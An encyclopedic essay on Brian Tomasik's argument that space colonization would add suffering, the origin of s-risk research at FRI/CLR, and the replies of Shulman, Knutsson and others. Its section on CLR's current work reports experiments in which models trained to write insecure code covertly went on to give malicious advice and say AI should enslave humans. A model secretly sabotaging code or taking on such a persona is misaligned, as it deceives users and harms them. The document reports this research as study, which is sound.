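# Space Colonization and Astronomical Suffering: Brian Tomasik's Argument and the Replies to It

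## The essay, its origins and the s-risk research it started

Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) is an essay about space colonization, meaning the spread of life, people or machines from Earth to other planets, stars and galaxies. Tomasik, a writer on ethics who left Microsoft in 2013 to do research, argues that colonization would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it. He thinks this would be true even if human values guided the future, and he doubts that they will. He puts the probability that colonization by humans or their post-human successors would increase suffering at about 70%. He advises people who share his worry to bargain with supporters of expansion and work on making a spacefaring future more humane if it comes, rather than try to keep humanity on Earth.

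Tomasik's 70% is the probability that colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents. He grants in a footnote that colonization would plausibly increase happiness as well, but he leaves happiness out of the estimate. The figure is therefore not the probability that suffering would outweigh happiness. Suppose that a future confined to Earth held 1 unit of suffering, and a colonized future held 100 units of suffering and 10,000 of happiness. Expansion would have added 99 units of suffering, but happiness would still outweigh suffering a hundred to one. Conversely, if colonists halved the misery of wild animals on other worlds but left those animals with more pain than pleasure, expansion would have reduced suffering and suffering would still outweigh happiness.

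### The moral background

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that a colonized universe could hold astronomical numbers of lives, in biological bodies or on computers. Because galaxies last for billions of years, settling them a few million years later would lose only a small part of that potential, while extinction would lose all of it. Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to maximize total happiness should care far more about whether humanity survives than about how fast it expands. On this view, the risks to avoid are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the good the future could hold. By the time Tomasik was writing, a growing number of people had drawn on this argument to conclude that reducing the risk of extinction was the most cost-effective way to do good.

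That step from many lives to a priority on survival depends on how one weighs happiness against suffering. Classical utilitarians hold that we should maximize happiness minus suffering, with equal amounts of each counting equally. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. An exchange rate, the number of units of happiness that a person thinks are needed to make up for one unit of suffering, expresses much of the difference. With H for the happiness in a future, S for its suffering and r for the exchange rate:

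value of the future = H − r × S

A future is then worth having only if H divided by S is greater than r. For a classical utilitarian, r is 1, and the imagined future with 10,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering is very good. At r = 100, its happiness and suffering cancel out, and at r = 1,000 it is a disaster. Some suffering-focused thinkers hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, so no finite r describes their view.

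Tomasik's own exchange rate between happiness and suffering is finite but very high. In December 2012 he wrote that it would take thousands of years of happy life to persuade him to accept one minute of burning at the stake. A thousand years contain more than half a billion minutes, although part of that ratio reflects how much more intense burning is than ordinary contentment. His values explain why added suffering matters so much to him, but the 70% estimate does not depend on them. A classical utilitarian could accept the estimate and still welcome expansion for the sake of the happiness.

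### How the text grew

The essay began as a reply to Rob Wiblin, who had asked for examples of futures that would involve a great deal of suffering. Wiblin was a member of the effective altruism movement, whose adherents use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. On 13 December 2011 Tomasik posted three examples on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians. The first was the spread of wild animals to other planets. The second was sentient simulations, computer models of minds or creatures detailed enough to have feelings. The third was suffering subroutines, parts of a larger computer system that suffer although nobody intended it, an idea Tomasik credited to Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk. Tomasik meant all three to help readers imagine such futures and did not claim that they were the most likely bad outcomes.

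A year later, in early December 2012, he turned the list into an argument. He wrote that people who work to prevent extinction tend to assume that human values will control the future if humanity survives. He thought it more likely that competition would push those values aside in favour of whatever spreads fastest, in which case preventing extinction might do harm. He considered promoting a world government strong enough to restrain such competition, but was unsure whether it would help, since humans might run more simulations of feeling creatures than an indifferent machine would. He preferred to work on humanity's values, especially concern for wild animals and for artificial minds that look nothing like us. Shulman posted a long rebuttal on 8 December. Tomasik replied the same day that it had made him think it more likely that the future would be good by the standards of people less averse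 to extreme pain than he is.

Tomasik first gave a number on 24 March 2013, when a friend asked him to set out the components of his view. He put the probability that colonization would cause more suffering than it reduces at about 75%. The heading of that addition included the phrase "net suffering", which readers could easily mistake for a claim about the balance of suffering and happiness. He made another major update in October 2013 and last edited the text on 2 July 2019. The figure is now about 70%, and he does not explain the drop. In both versions he presents the number as what he would say if he had to make an estimate, so the five-point change carries little information.

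Tomasik changed his practical advice more than he changed the number. In March 2013 he ended by urging people to temper enthusiasm for a technological future within a few decades, before it was too late. The current version drops that call and follows the argument with a long section on cooperating with supporters of colonization. Tomasik writes in the acknowledgements that Shulman persuaded him to favor cooperation, though he resisted at first.

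### The institute and the term "s-risk"

While Tomasik was still revising the essay, an organization formed around the same concern. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Tomasik opened a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to name a new body that would research future suffering. It was founded that month as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). FRI was small. Its own record, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, shows that unpaid volunteers did all the work in 2013 and that expenses in 2014 were 28,422 US dollars. In *Our Mission*, Lukas Gloor described FRI's purpose as research on how best to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future, with subjects ranging from ethics and consciousness to game theory and AI policy.

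In September 2016 David Althaus and Gloor published *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* with FRI. They objected that Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers both extinction and futures full of misery, although on many views misery on that scale is far worse than extinction. They therefore introduced suffering risks, or s-risks, defined as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" means significant relative to the expected future suffering that people's actions can affect.

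An example in the paper shows that an s-risk need not be an existential risk. In a future that already contains 10^35 happy individuals, an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings. The event is an s-risk because the unhappy beings number more than a million billion times the people alive today. But happy individuals still outnumber them ten billion to one. Humanity has survived and kept nearly all the good it could have had, so Althaus and Gloor do not count the event as an existential risk, though they allow that the future would have been slightly better if the 10^25 had been happy too. If all these lives are equally intense, the balance is negative only for someone who gives suffering more than ten billion times the weight of happiness.

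Althaus and Gloor expected the future to contain more happiness than suffering, and plausibly a good deal more, provided that extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. That average depends heavily on a few unlikely futures with vast amounts of happiness, so the median future is less likely to be positive. They compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over all possible futures, some wonderful and some terrible. The tickets are worth buying, by a person's own values, only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds that person's exchange rate, which is the condition H/S > r again. They recommended that people with a high exchange rate try to ensure that as few tickets as possible carry a terrible outcome.

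They argue that such outcomes deserve attention partly because there are many ways one could come about. Each scenario may be improbable, but the chance that at least one happens can still be considerable. For example, if ten independent scenarios each have a 2% probability, the chance of at least one is about 18%. However, the scenarios in this literature are not independent. Most of them require that computers can host suffering, and if that is false, nearly all of them fail together. This makes the combined probability lower than it would be if the scenarios were independent.

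Althaus and Gloor wrote that Tomasik "essentially coined the term". That is generous, because his essay uses neither "suffering risk" nor "s-risk", though its title comes close. They owed more to his ideas. They referred readers to the essay for the scenarios, and he had already made their central recommendation, to improve the quality of the future and not only ensure that there is one. They also raised a danger he had not developed, that an indifferent party in conflict with a compassionate one could threaten to create suffering as a means of extortion.

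Max Daniel of FRI took the idea to a wider audience in June 2017, in a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston. In the published notes, *S-risks* (2017), Daniel classified risks by how many individuals they would affect and how bad the outcome would be for each. An s-risk is extreme on both measures, with severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. Daniel was comparing s-risks with past suffering on Earth, whereas Althaus and Gloor had compared them in 2016 with the suffering expected in the future. If the expected amount is already enormous, an event could cause more suffering than has occurred in Earth's history and still be negligible by the 2016 standard.

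Daniel also presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, which seems to contradict the example of the 10^25 unhappy beings. A passage he revised in June 2019 removes most of the conflict. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and the rest full of happiness, someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity reaching its full potential. For that person, an s-risk would have come true without an existential catastrophe.

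In the talk, Daniel also discussed what could cause s-risks. He thought that evil intent made up only "a tiny part" of the problem. Suffering could arise by accident, for instance if the first sentient machines could not tell anyone they were in pain. It could also arise if a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that uses all the resources it can reach to pursue a goal pointless to humans, ran sentient simulations for its research. These two routes are close to Tomasik's. Daniel gave equal weight to a third route, conflict, in which agents competing for resources may cause great suffering even when all of them dislike suffering. He judged s-risks to be not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, but gave no figure. The organization was later more cautious in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which describes the worst s-risks as seeming much less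 likely than human extinction. The two judgements are compatible, since the later one covers only the worst cases.

FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) on 6 March 2020. In its announcement, the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) called the old name confusing and grandiose for a small research group. The staff chose the new name from more than 600 ideas and left out the word "suffering" because academics tended to associate it with direct charity or activism on present-day causes. By then the organization had moved to London, hired Jesse Clifton as research director and published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems. It was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity, until the end of 2021, when it became an independent British charity.

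### What the Center works on now

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) *Research* page, two research agendas cover most of its current work, and both concern the behaviour of AI systems. They took their present shape during a year of leadership changes. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that Clifton, by then executive director, stepped down in January 2025 and that the next research director left in August.

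The empirical agenda deals with personas in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A persona is a bundle of character traits that tend to occur together in the text from which a model learns. Training that rewards one trait can bring out the others. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and their collaborators trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models' responses on unrelated subjects then included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans, and in some models as many as half of the responses were misaligned. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* connects such findings to s-risks on the grounds that if a powerful AI acquired traits such as sadism or spite, the outcome could be significantly worse than the destruction of everything valuable. In its *Summer Update 2026*, CLR announced that it would narrow this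 work to malevolent personas.

The other agenda continues the work on conflict. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource before either can see what the other has done. The demands cannot both be met, and a destructive conflict may follow. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. One version gives an AI a surrogate goal, something extra to care about, so that an extortionist threatens the surrogate instead of what the AI's makers value. In another, the parties agree to abide by the result of a simulated war if bargaining fails. Tomasik's essay lists detailed simulations of warfare among its sources of suffering, so by his standards the simulated war would be an improvement only if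 nobody inside it could feel.

Little of the argument about colonization remains in these plans. The clearest trace is half a sentence in the persona agenda, where the Center on Long-Term Risk says it would rather misaligned AIs be "non-space-faring than space-faring". That preference fits Tomasik's reasoning, because an indifferent AI that stays near Earth has far less energy and matter to create suffering minds with. The Center doesn't argue for the preference in the agenda or mention it again. It has kept more of the moral outlook. Its *About us* page still names reducing involuntary suffering as its primary ethical focus, includes animals and possible artificial minds in that concern, and holds that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering.

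The supposed cause of the suffering has changed the most. In most of Tomasik's scenarios, suffering is a by-product of science, industry or a love of nature, and Daniel gave evil intent almost no weight. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now writes that it is "primarily concerned with threat models involving the deliberate creation of suffering". The change is smaller than it sounds, because deliberate creation includes carrying out threats made in a conflict, which doesn't require enjoying anyone's pain. But the current agenda also covers spite, sadism and the wish to punish outside any conflict. CLR's reasons for studying personas are practical and don't bear on the 70% estimate: researchers have no access to the future systems that worry them, no single path to catastrophe stands out, and they can run experiments on today's language models.

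## Tomasik's case that space colonization would add suffering

Tomasik first doubts that human values would direct space colonization, then argues that colonization could cause suffering even if they did.

### Why human values may lose control

His first reason for doubt comes from *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), in which Nick Bostrom imagined that people could copy their minds onto computers. These "uploads" could duplicate themselves almost instantly, so their numbers might double within days. Because no economy grows that fast, average income would fall to subsistence level. Uploads that spent everything on work and copying would outcompete those that spent resources on friendship, play or art.

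Bostrom described two ways this could end. In one, uploads gradually hand over their mental functions to specialized modules until no conscious being is left. In the other, the workers may still be conscious but do only repetitive labour. He did not predict either outcome, but he argued that if competition does lead that way, only a "singleton" could prevent it. A singleton is a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government or a stable alliance. Any lesser power that protected leisure and consciousness would fall behind its rivals.

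Tomasik thinks a singleton is necessary for human values to shape the future, but not enough. The singleton could be an AI with a goal that humans find pointless, its designers could be selfish, or its values could drift as it redesigned itself. He also cites Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that an AI in sole control of Earth might still fear extraterrestrial rivals and rush to build more powerful successors without being able to check that they shared its goals. Because all of these failures would have to be avoided, Tomasik concludes that the probability of human values shaping the future may not be very large.

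Some people reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act on it. Tomasik doubts there is a moral truth to discover, and he doesn't think knowing it would be enough to make a being act on it. Many brilliant people know how much farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway, and an AI might have no empathy.

However, a future without human values need not contain more suffering. In Bostrom's first scenario, no one who can feel anything is left. Bostrom considers that a catastrophe, but someone who cared only about suffering would have little objection to it. Tomasik therefore also needs reasons to think that an expanding civilization would contain minds that suffer. He names four sources of suffering, all of which could arise under human control.

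### Four sources of suffering

The most familiar source of added suffering is wild animals. *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering* (Tomasik 2014) discusses two ways humans could spread them to other planets. Terraforming means changing a planet's atmosphere and chemistry until microbes, then plants and perhaps animals can live there. Directed panspermia means sending microbes or other seeds of life to distant planets and leaving the rest to evolution. Both have supporters. Michael Mautner, for instance, proposes maximizing the total mass of living matter over time, measured in kilogram-years. O'Brien points out in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* that humans will probably never see the results of a panspermia mission, so its supporters have to appeal to something other than human welfare.

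Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, explain why new ecosystems would contain so much suffering. In a stable population, only one offspring per parent survives to adulthood on average. If a pair of animals has 1,000 young, about 998 die early, often from hunger, bad weather or attacks by other animals. Species that have many young are also the quickest to colonize new areas. Horta and Rozas make that point about warming regions of Earth, but it applies equally to a newly terraformed planet. They expect limited resources and natural selection to favor such species on other worlds too. They add that life could spread by accident, since nobody can completely sterilize a spacecraft. In 2019 an Israeli lander carrying tardigrades, animals no more than about a millimetre long, crashed on the Moon.

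A reply to Tomasik, *The unproven and unprovable case for net wild animal suffering*, objects that adding up animals' good and bad experiences takes "immense speculation." This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that wild animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, as Horta and Rozas do for many species. Tomasik's claim about added suffering doesn't require this calculation, because creating new animals adds suffering if they suffer at all, however much happiness they also experience.

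Sentient simulations, the second source, could serve several purposes. Scientists might simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to estimate what alien life is like, and each run could contain vast numbers of animals that die young. Tomasik explains in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that crude models might not be enough, because the only way to find out what some complex systems do may be to run them in detail. An AI might plan a war the way some game-playing programs choose a move, by playing out many possible continuations, and it might need realistic soldiers in every simulated battle. People might also build virtual worlds for pleasure, with sentient monsters to fight or insects caught in a spider's web in the background.

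Tomasik's third source, suffering subroutines, would be part of the systems that do a civilization's work. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), he imagines an AI that divides a physics problem among research teams, which compete for computing power. The AI could motivate them with small pleasures for each discovery, or with constant discomfort that a discovery briefly relieves. If both methods worked equally well, an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to avoid using discomfort.

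Tomasik thinks such components might feel something because of global workspace theory. According to this theory, many brain processes work in parallel and compete for attention, and consciousness is the broadcast of the winner's information to all the others. Tomasik finds the same pattern in software, stock exchanges and news reporting. A sceptic could object that a theory must be mistaken if it implies that a newsroom is conscious. In the dialogue, the sceptical character asks whether news reports and stock exchanges really are conscious, and the character named Brian answers that he doesn't know.

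Unforeseen developments are the fourth source. Tomasik's example is a discovery that provides enormous new computing power. He expects that most people would use it to run many more minds, some of which would suffer terribly.

### Cosmic rescue missions and the 70% estimate

Expansion could also relieve suffering. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for sending probes to help animals on other planets. In *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, Pearce (2025) distinguishes two kinds of mission. One would "retire" an alien biosphere by phasing out its life, which he considers politically unacceptable. The other would reprogram its animals so that they no longer suffered.

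Tomasik likes the idea but expects expansion to spread more animal suffering than rescue missions would end:

- Nobody has found alien life, and most of it may be bacteria or plants. Animals from Earth, by contrast, are known to be sentient.
- More planets may be able to support life than already have it, which would leave more places to seed than to rescue. Almost any planet could be turned into computers that simulate wild animals.
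- A capsule of microbes is easier to build and send than a probe that can remake or sterilize a biosphere.
- Environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and others would not want to spend the energy.

Tomasik makes similar comparisons for the other sources. Colonists might meet aliens who run cruel simulations and persuade them to be kinder. But colonists would also run their own simulations, and these would more often contain minds like ours, which are more likely to be sentient. Colonists might also teach aliens to design more humane subroutines, though Tomasik calls this speculative. He thinks most powers gained from unforeseen discoveries could be used to create or prevent suffering, and that the human urge to promote life makes people more likely to create minds.

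These comparisons are the background to Tomasik's estimate of a 70% chance that colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate leaves out happiness and anything that people worried about suffering might gain by bargaining. It largely assumes a civilization with recognizably human values, so it does not cover a takeover by an AI with alien goals. Tomasik did not calculate it from separate probabilities for the four sources. It also does not indicate how large the increase or decrease in suffering would be. If colonization had a 70% chance of adding 1 unit of suffering and a 30% chance of removing 10, it would reduce suffering on average.

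Biological animals may account for little of the total suffering. kbog (2019) objected on a forum for effective altruists that terraforming wastes nearly all of a planet's rock to support one thin layer of life. *A vision for anthropocentrism to supplant wild animal suffering* argued that purpose-built habitats would soon replace terraforming, and that people would feel responsible for the animals they put there. Tomasik agreed in a comment that terraforming and directed panspermia, if they happen at all, will be brief preludes to a much longer artificial future. He said he mentions them mainly because they are less speculative and people already discuss them. But he rejected the hope that people would feel responsible for the animals. He thought concern for the suffering of animal-like creatures would probably be a distant memory within 5,000 years, like the worship of ancient Egyptian gods.

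### The energy argument

That concession makes Tomasik's case depend on computers, which are the subject of his energy argument. He supposes, contrary to his own expectations, that every planet within reach has suffering animals and that colonists are committed to helping them. He still expects total suffering to rise, because life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilization that harvested the rest could run vastly more minds on computers than the planet ever supported.

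The fraction is easy to calculate. A planet of radius R blocks a disc of light with area πR². At the planet's distance d, the star's light has spread over a sphere with area 4πd². The planet's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d²

Earth's radius is about 6,370 km and its distance from the Sun about 150 million km, which gives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one part in 2.2 billion.

Now suppose that a star like the Sun has one planet like Earth. Colonists end all the suffering on it and use the star's whole output for computing. Total suffering falls only if

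suffering per unit of energy in computing < (suffering per unit of sunlight reaching the planet) / 2.2 billion

If computing caused a millionth as much suffering per unit of energy as life on the planet had, the total would still be about 2,200 times what the colonists had ended. If they captured only 1% of the star's output, suffering per unit of energy would have to fall by a factor of 22 million to avoid a net increase. If most stars have no inhabited planet, there is less suffering to end, so it would have to fall even further.

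If the computers suffer at all, no plausible adjustment to these figures changes the result. Colonists might never achieve a two-billionfold reduction by gradually making machines more humane, but they would achieve it at once if their computers felt nothing. Tomasik allows for this by making an exception for computing with an exceedingly low density of suffering. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether computers can suffer, and the argument gives no reason to think that they can.

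This also limits how confident anyone can be in the 70%. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that digital minds can suffer, and is certain that expansion would add suffering if they can. To reach 70% overall, that person must also think there is a 40% chance that expansion would add suffering if digital minds can't suffer, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. In that case, the added suffering would have to come mostly from biological life, which Tomasik expects to play only a brief part.

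### Whether computers can suffer, and how anyone could tell

Pearce said flatly in his 2025 talk that digital computers are "zombies", systems that process information without any experience. A mind binds many features, such as the colour and shape of an object, into a single experience. Pearce holds that this binding depends on quantum effects and that classical computers work only because such effects are suppressed. He calls his explanation a testable conjecture, but he offered no experimental result supporting it in the talk, and it is a minority view.

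If Pearce is right, Tomasik's argument largely fails. Simulations and subroutines would add no suffering, and machines could carry out rescue missions without creating new victims. Pearce thinks only AI could carry out these missions, because he considers human spacefaring unrealistic. But he asks how machines without feelings could tell which creatures have feelings.

Horta and Rozas are more open to digital sentience. They think it is less feasible than creating new animals by altering existing ones, but perhaps more feasible than building organisms from scratch. No accepted test yet exists for whether a machine feels anything. The text a language model produces about its own feelings can't settle the question either, because the model was trained on human descriptions of feelings.

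Even if some computers do suffer, it may be impossible to say how much. Tomasik himself sets out the difficulties in *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, including that of telling suffering from happiness. Some AI systems learn by trying to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Negative rewards do not necessarily indicate pain, because adding the same constant to every reward may leave behaviour unchanged. In a task that never ends, an agent that receives +5 or −8 makes the same choices as one that receives +15 or +2, although the second never gets a negative reward.

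Counting is also difficult. If 20 programs write to the same part of a disk in turn, each overwriting the last, one could say that 19 of them had their goals frustrated, or that all 20 succeeded because their goal was to have something written there. It is also unclear where one subroutine ends and the next begins.

Tomasik's answer is to consider many interpretations of a system and weight each by its plausibility:

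value of a process = sum of (value of each interpretation × its plausibility)

If seriously frustrating someone's goals has a value of −100, and a video-game enemy has goals only in a sense that is 0.001 plausible, killing the enemy counts for −0.1. The formula makes the judgement explicit but does not supply the plausibilities, which Tomasik thinks are partly moral choices. He compares the question to whether a boulder is more like a table or a chair, so on his view no measurement could fully settle how much suffering a unit of computing contains. He is undecided about how much simple subroutines matter. He considers animal-like minds far more important per unit of computing, but ordinary software may be far more common.

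### Paperclip maximizers

Tomasik argues that an AI indifferent to humans could still cause a lot of suffering, even though a paperclip maximizer might seem to reduce it by destroying animal life wherever it went and leaving only paperclips. An AI able to take over the world would have to be generally intelligent, he says, and would do more than make paperclips. It would study science, perhaps by experimenting on sentient creatures. It would need robots to run its mines and factories, and engineers to design them, and some of these workers could suffer. Some AIs might cause less suffering than humans would, especially those with a goal of minimizing something, such as cancer or death.

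In his essay on AI for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik compared a typical rogue AI with one inspired by human values. He used arbitrary units and said the numbers were made up. Negative numbers stand for suffering caused and positive numbers for suffering prevented. The totals below are sums of his figures.

| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
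| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Wild animals that environmentalists preserve | – | −0.2 |
| Simulations of nature for environmentalists | – | −3 |
| Other simulations that humans value for themselves | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Unforeseen ways to enlarge the physical universe | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
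| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

The totals are too close, and the numbers too rough, to say which AI would be worse. Tomasik expects human empathy to make experiments less painful, but he also expects humans to want far more simulated minds. Wild animals account for less than a thousandth of the harm in the human column, in line with his later reply to kbog. The table omits another danger Tomasik mentions, that designers might get an AI's values almost right. For instance, they might ask for vast numbers of happy simulated people and get imperfect copies because the AI saved on detail.

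### Suffering in ordinary matter

The +50 stands for discoveries that would mostly reduce suffering. Tomasik's main example is the possibility that ordinary physical processes contain suffering. He gives a probability of perhaps 10% that, after enough reflection, he would see suffering in significant portions of the whole multiverse. Descendants with advanced technology might then re-engineer those processes, which an extinct humanity could not do, and most people would agree to it if it reduced happiness only slightly.

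The 10% may understate how seriously Tomasik takes this. In *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics*, he writes that he at first doubted the idea that basic physical operations could together deserve significant moral weight, but has "since come to embrace it". In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Magnus Vinding, another writer on suffering-focused ethics, accepts that nobody can rule out suffering in bacteria or fundamental physics, but sees good reasons to doubt it.

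If matter itself suffers, the amount could far exceed anything that animals or computers add. Relieving a small fraction of it could outweigh all the harm from Tomasik's four sources, so even a 10% chance could decide whether expansion increases suffering on average. The effect could go either way, because people able to change physical processes might also create more of them. Tomasik's made-up scores for a human-inspired AI were −70 for that danger and +50 for the hope of relief.

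## The reply that future happiness will outweigh the suffering

Tomasik once asked other effective altruists how likely it was that "human-inspired colonization of space will cause net suffering if it happens". Pablo Stafforini, a classical utilitarian, took this to mean that suffering would outweigh happiness and gave it a probability of 1%. He added that Tomasik might have meant an increase over the suffering that existed before colonization, and gave that 99%. Tomasik had meant to count only suffering, and he later reworded the statement to say that colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents. Stafforini has since withdrawn both figures, but they were consistent, because they answered different questions.

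Tomasik puts the chance that colonization creates more suffering than happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would weigh them, at slightly below 50%. He starts from even odds because nobody knows whether a random collection of minds would contain more suffering or more happiness. An altruistic or egalitarian civilization might produce a large surplus of happiness. But small elites have often ruled powerless majorities, and future societies might ignore most of their sentient beings, as ours ignores animals.

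Tomasik was more pessimistic in February 2012, when Ruairi (2012) asked other utilitarians for their odds in *should we be optimistic or pessimistic about the future?* If humanity survived and became post-human, he guessed a 22% chance of more happiness than suffering, 25% of about equal amounts and 53% of more suffering. But these included a 17% chance of "vastly" more happiness and only a 13% chance of "vastly" more suffering. If a vast surplus is the same size in both directions, and at least nine times as large as a modest one, these guesses imply more happiness than suffering on average.

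Suffering can be very likely to outweigh happiness even when the average balance across possible futures is strongly positive. For example, suppose nine of ten equally likely futures each contain 1 unit of happiness and 2 of suffering, while the tenth contains 1,000 of happiness and 2 of suffering. The chance of a negative balance is 90%, yet average happiness is about 50 times average suffering. Tomasik acknowledges that a few improbable futures may largely determine the average in this way, and that very good futures are plausibly more likely than very bad ones.

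### Whether happiness costs more energy than pain

The energy that Tomasik expects colonists to harvest from stars could run happy minds as well as suffering ones. In Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), the subject is hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy, and a counterpart designed for pain. Shulman called them hedonium and dolorium. Unless someone gave a reason to think otherwise, he expected that

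pleasure per joule from hedonium = pain per joule from dolorium

One objection is that the worst pains seem much stronger than the best pleasures. The usual answer, which other effective altruists credit largely to Shulman, is that this asymmetry is a product of evolution. A predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing in a moment, while no single meal or mating adds nearly as much to them, so natural selection would have favored pains that are stronger than any pleasure. People who design minds would not have to copy this asymmetry, and could perhaps create pleasures more intense than any animal has felt.

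If happiness and suffering take the same energy to produce, the balance depends mainly on what colonists choose to make. Suppose they spend 99% of their energy on ordinary computing, which causes 1 unit of suffering per unit of energy, and 1% on hedonium, which yields 1,000 units of happiness per unit of energy. They would then produce about ten times as much happiness as suffering. Shulman similarly suggested, in a discussion with readers, that a passionate minority could create enough hedonium to offset a much larger quantity of unpleasant simulations, much as people buy carbon offsets. This would satisfy a classical utilitarian, but it would not remove any of the suffering, so it does not answer Tomasik's claim that colonization would add suffering.

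The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) replied that Shulman had not said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compared the question to asking whether a joule produces more fear or more pride. One academic proposal is to count the smallest differences in feeling that a subject can notice. But it is unclear what would count as such a difference in a machine, and a machine built to produce as many of them as possible might not seem to us to be suffering especially badly.

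Knutsson also pointed out that the equation leaves out the cost of creating the hardware and its software. Even if machines for pleasure and machines for pain ran equally well, those for pain might be cheaper or easier to build. Differences in the cost of software design would shrink on a cosmic scale, because engineers need to design a program only once and can then copy it, but any difference in manufacturing costs would remain. The equation also does not measure intensity. Two machines could produce equal totals per joule even if one produced mild pleasures in many minds and the other agony in a few. This difference matters to anyone who thinks extreme suffering deserves special weight.

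### Whether people who want happy lives could keep up

Tomasik's first reason for pessimism was that competition might replace human values with whatever spreads fastest. Shulman answered this in another 2012 post. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who have rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible, and their colonies contain either much less welfare or more misery than happiness.

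Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would keep up with the Locusts by expanding first and creating happy lives later. Each side would send out robotic probes that build copies of themselves at every star they reach. Such a probe already needs an AI, star maps and a library of engineering knowledge. Instructions to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to this information. Because engines, fuel and shielding make up most of a probe's mass, the extra data might slow it by only one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind.

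Because space is expanding, galaxies beyond a few billion light-years are receding too fast for anyone to reach. The race therefore ends before the Locusts can gain much from that difference, though in an endless universe it would eventually decide the outcome. Probes could also check their instructions against spare copies, which would make them far less prone to mutation than living things.

The Locusts might waste resources to gain speed, for example by taking apart whole solar systems for rocket fuel. The economist Robin Hanson calls this burning the cosmic commons. Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would do some of this too, but stop once few unclaimed galaxies remained. Hanson agreed that the strategy could work for a group that controlled a large share of the frontier at the start, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control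 into a probe is easier than finding a patient human.

The example shows that concern for welfare need not be a handicap during the race between galaxies, but it does not show that people with that concern will control the probes when the race begins. Bostrom's scenario of competing uploads takes place before then. Shulman counts an even split of the universe as half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly, provided that neither side wastes its share. If the Locusts' half is full of misery, the result is less than half as good and adds an astronomical amount of suffering.

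### What powerful descendants would want

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, two effective altruists, asked in 2018 whether efforts to prevent human extinction do more good than harm. Since most future beings would live in futures with space colonization, they had to judge whether those futures would be good.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz began by extrapolating from the present. For every human there are three or four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, about 10,000 wild vertebrates and at least 100 million insects and spiders. They thought that most human lives are good and that the lives of factory-farmed animals and most small wild animals are probably bad, so the total depends on how much each animal counts. A colonized future came out good overall when they weighted animals by their number of neurons, but bad when they used the square root of that number. An animal with a millionth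 of a human's neurons counts for a millionth of a human under the first rule and a thousandth under the second. They had low confidence in the model's assumptions and drew no conclusion from it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is about what future agents will want. These agents might want what we would want after careful reflection, the opposite, or something unrelated. Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered the opposite very unlikely, because the number of possible goals is enormous and few of them are the reverse of ours. They therefore expected powerful agents to create many more minds designed for happiness than minds designed for misery. Minds of either kind would feel much more per unit of resources than minds designed for work, so they would largely determine the balance of happiness and suffering. They concluded that colonization has positive expected value on a majority, though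 not an overwhelming majority, of the moral views that judge outcomes by welfare. They thought it would be negative only on views that focus quite strongly on preventing suffering.

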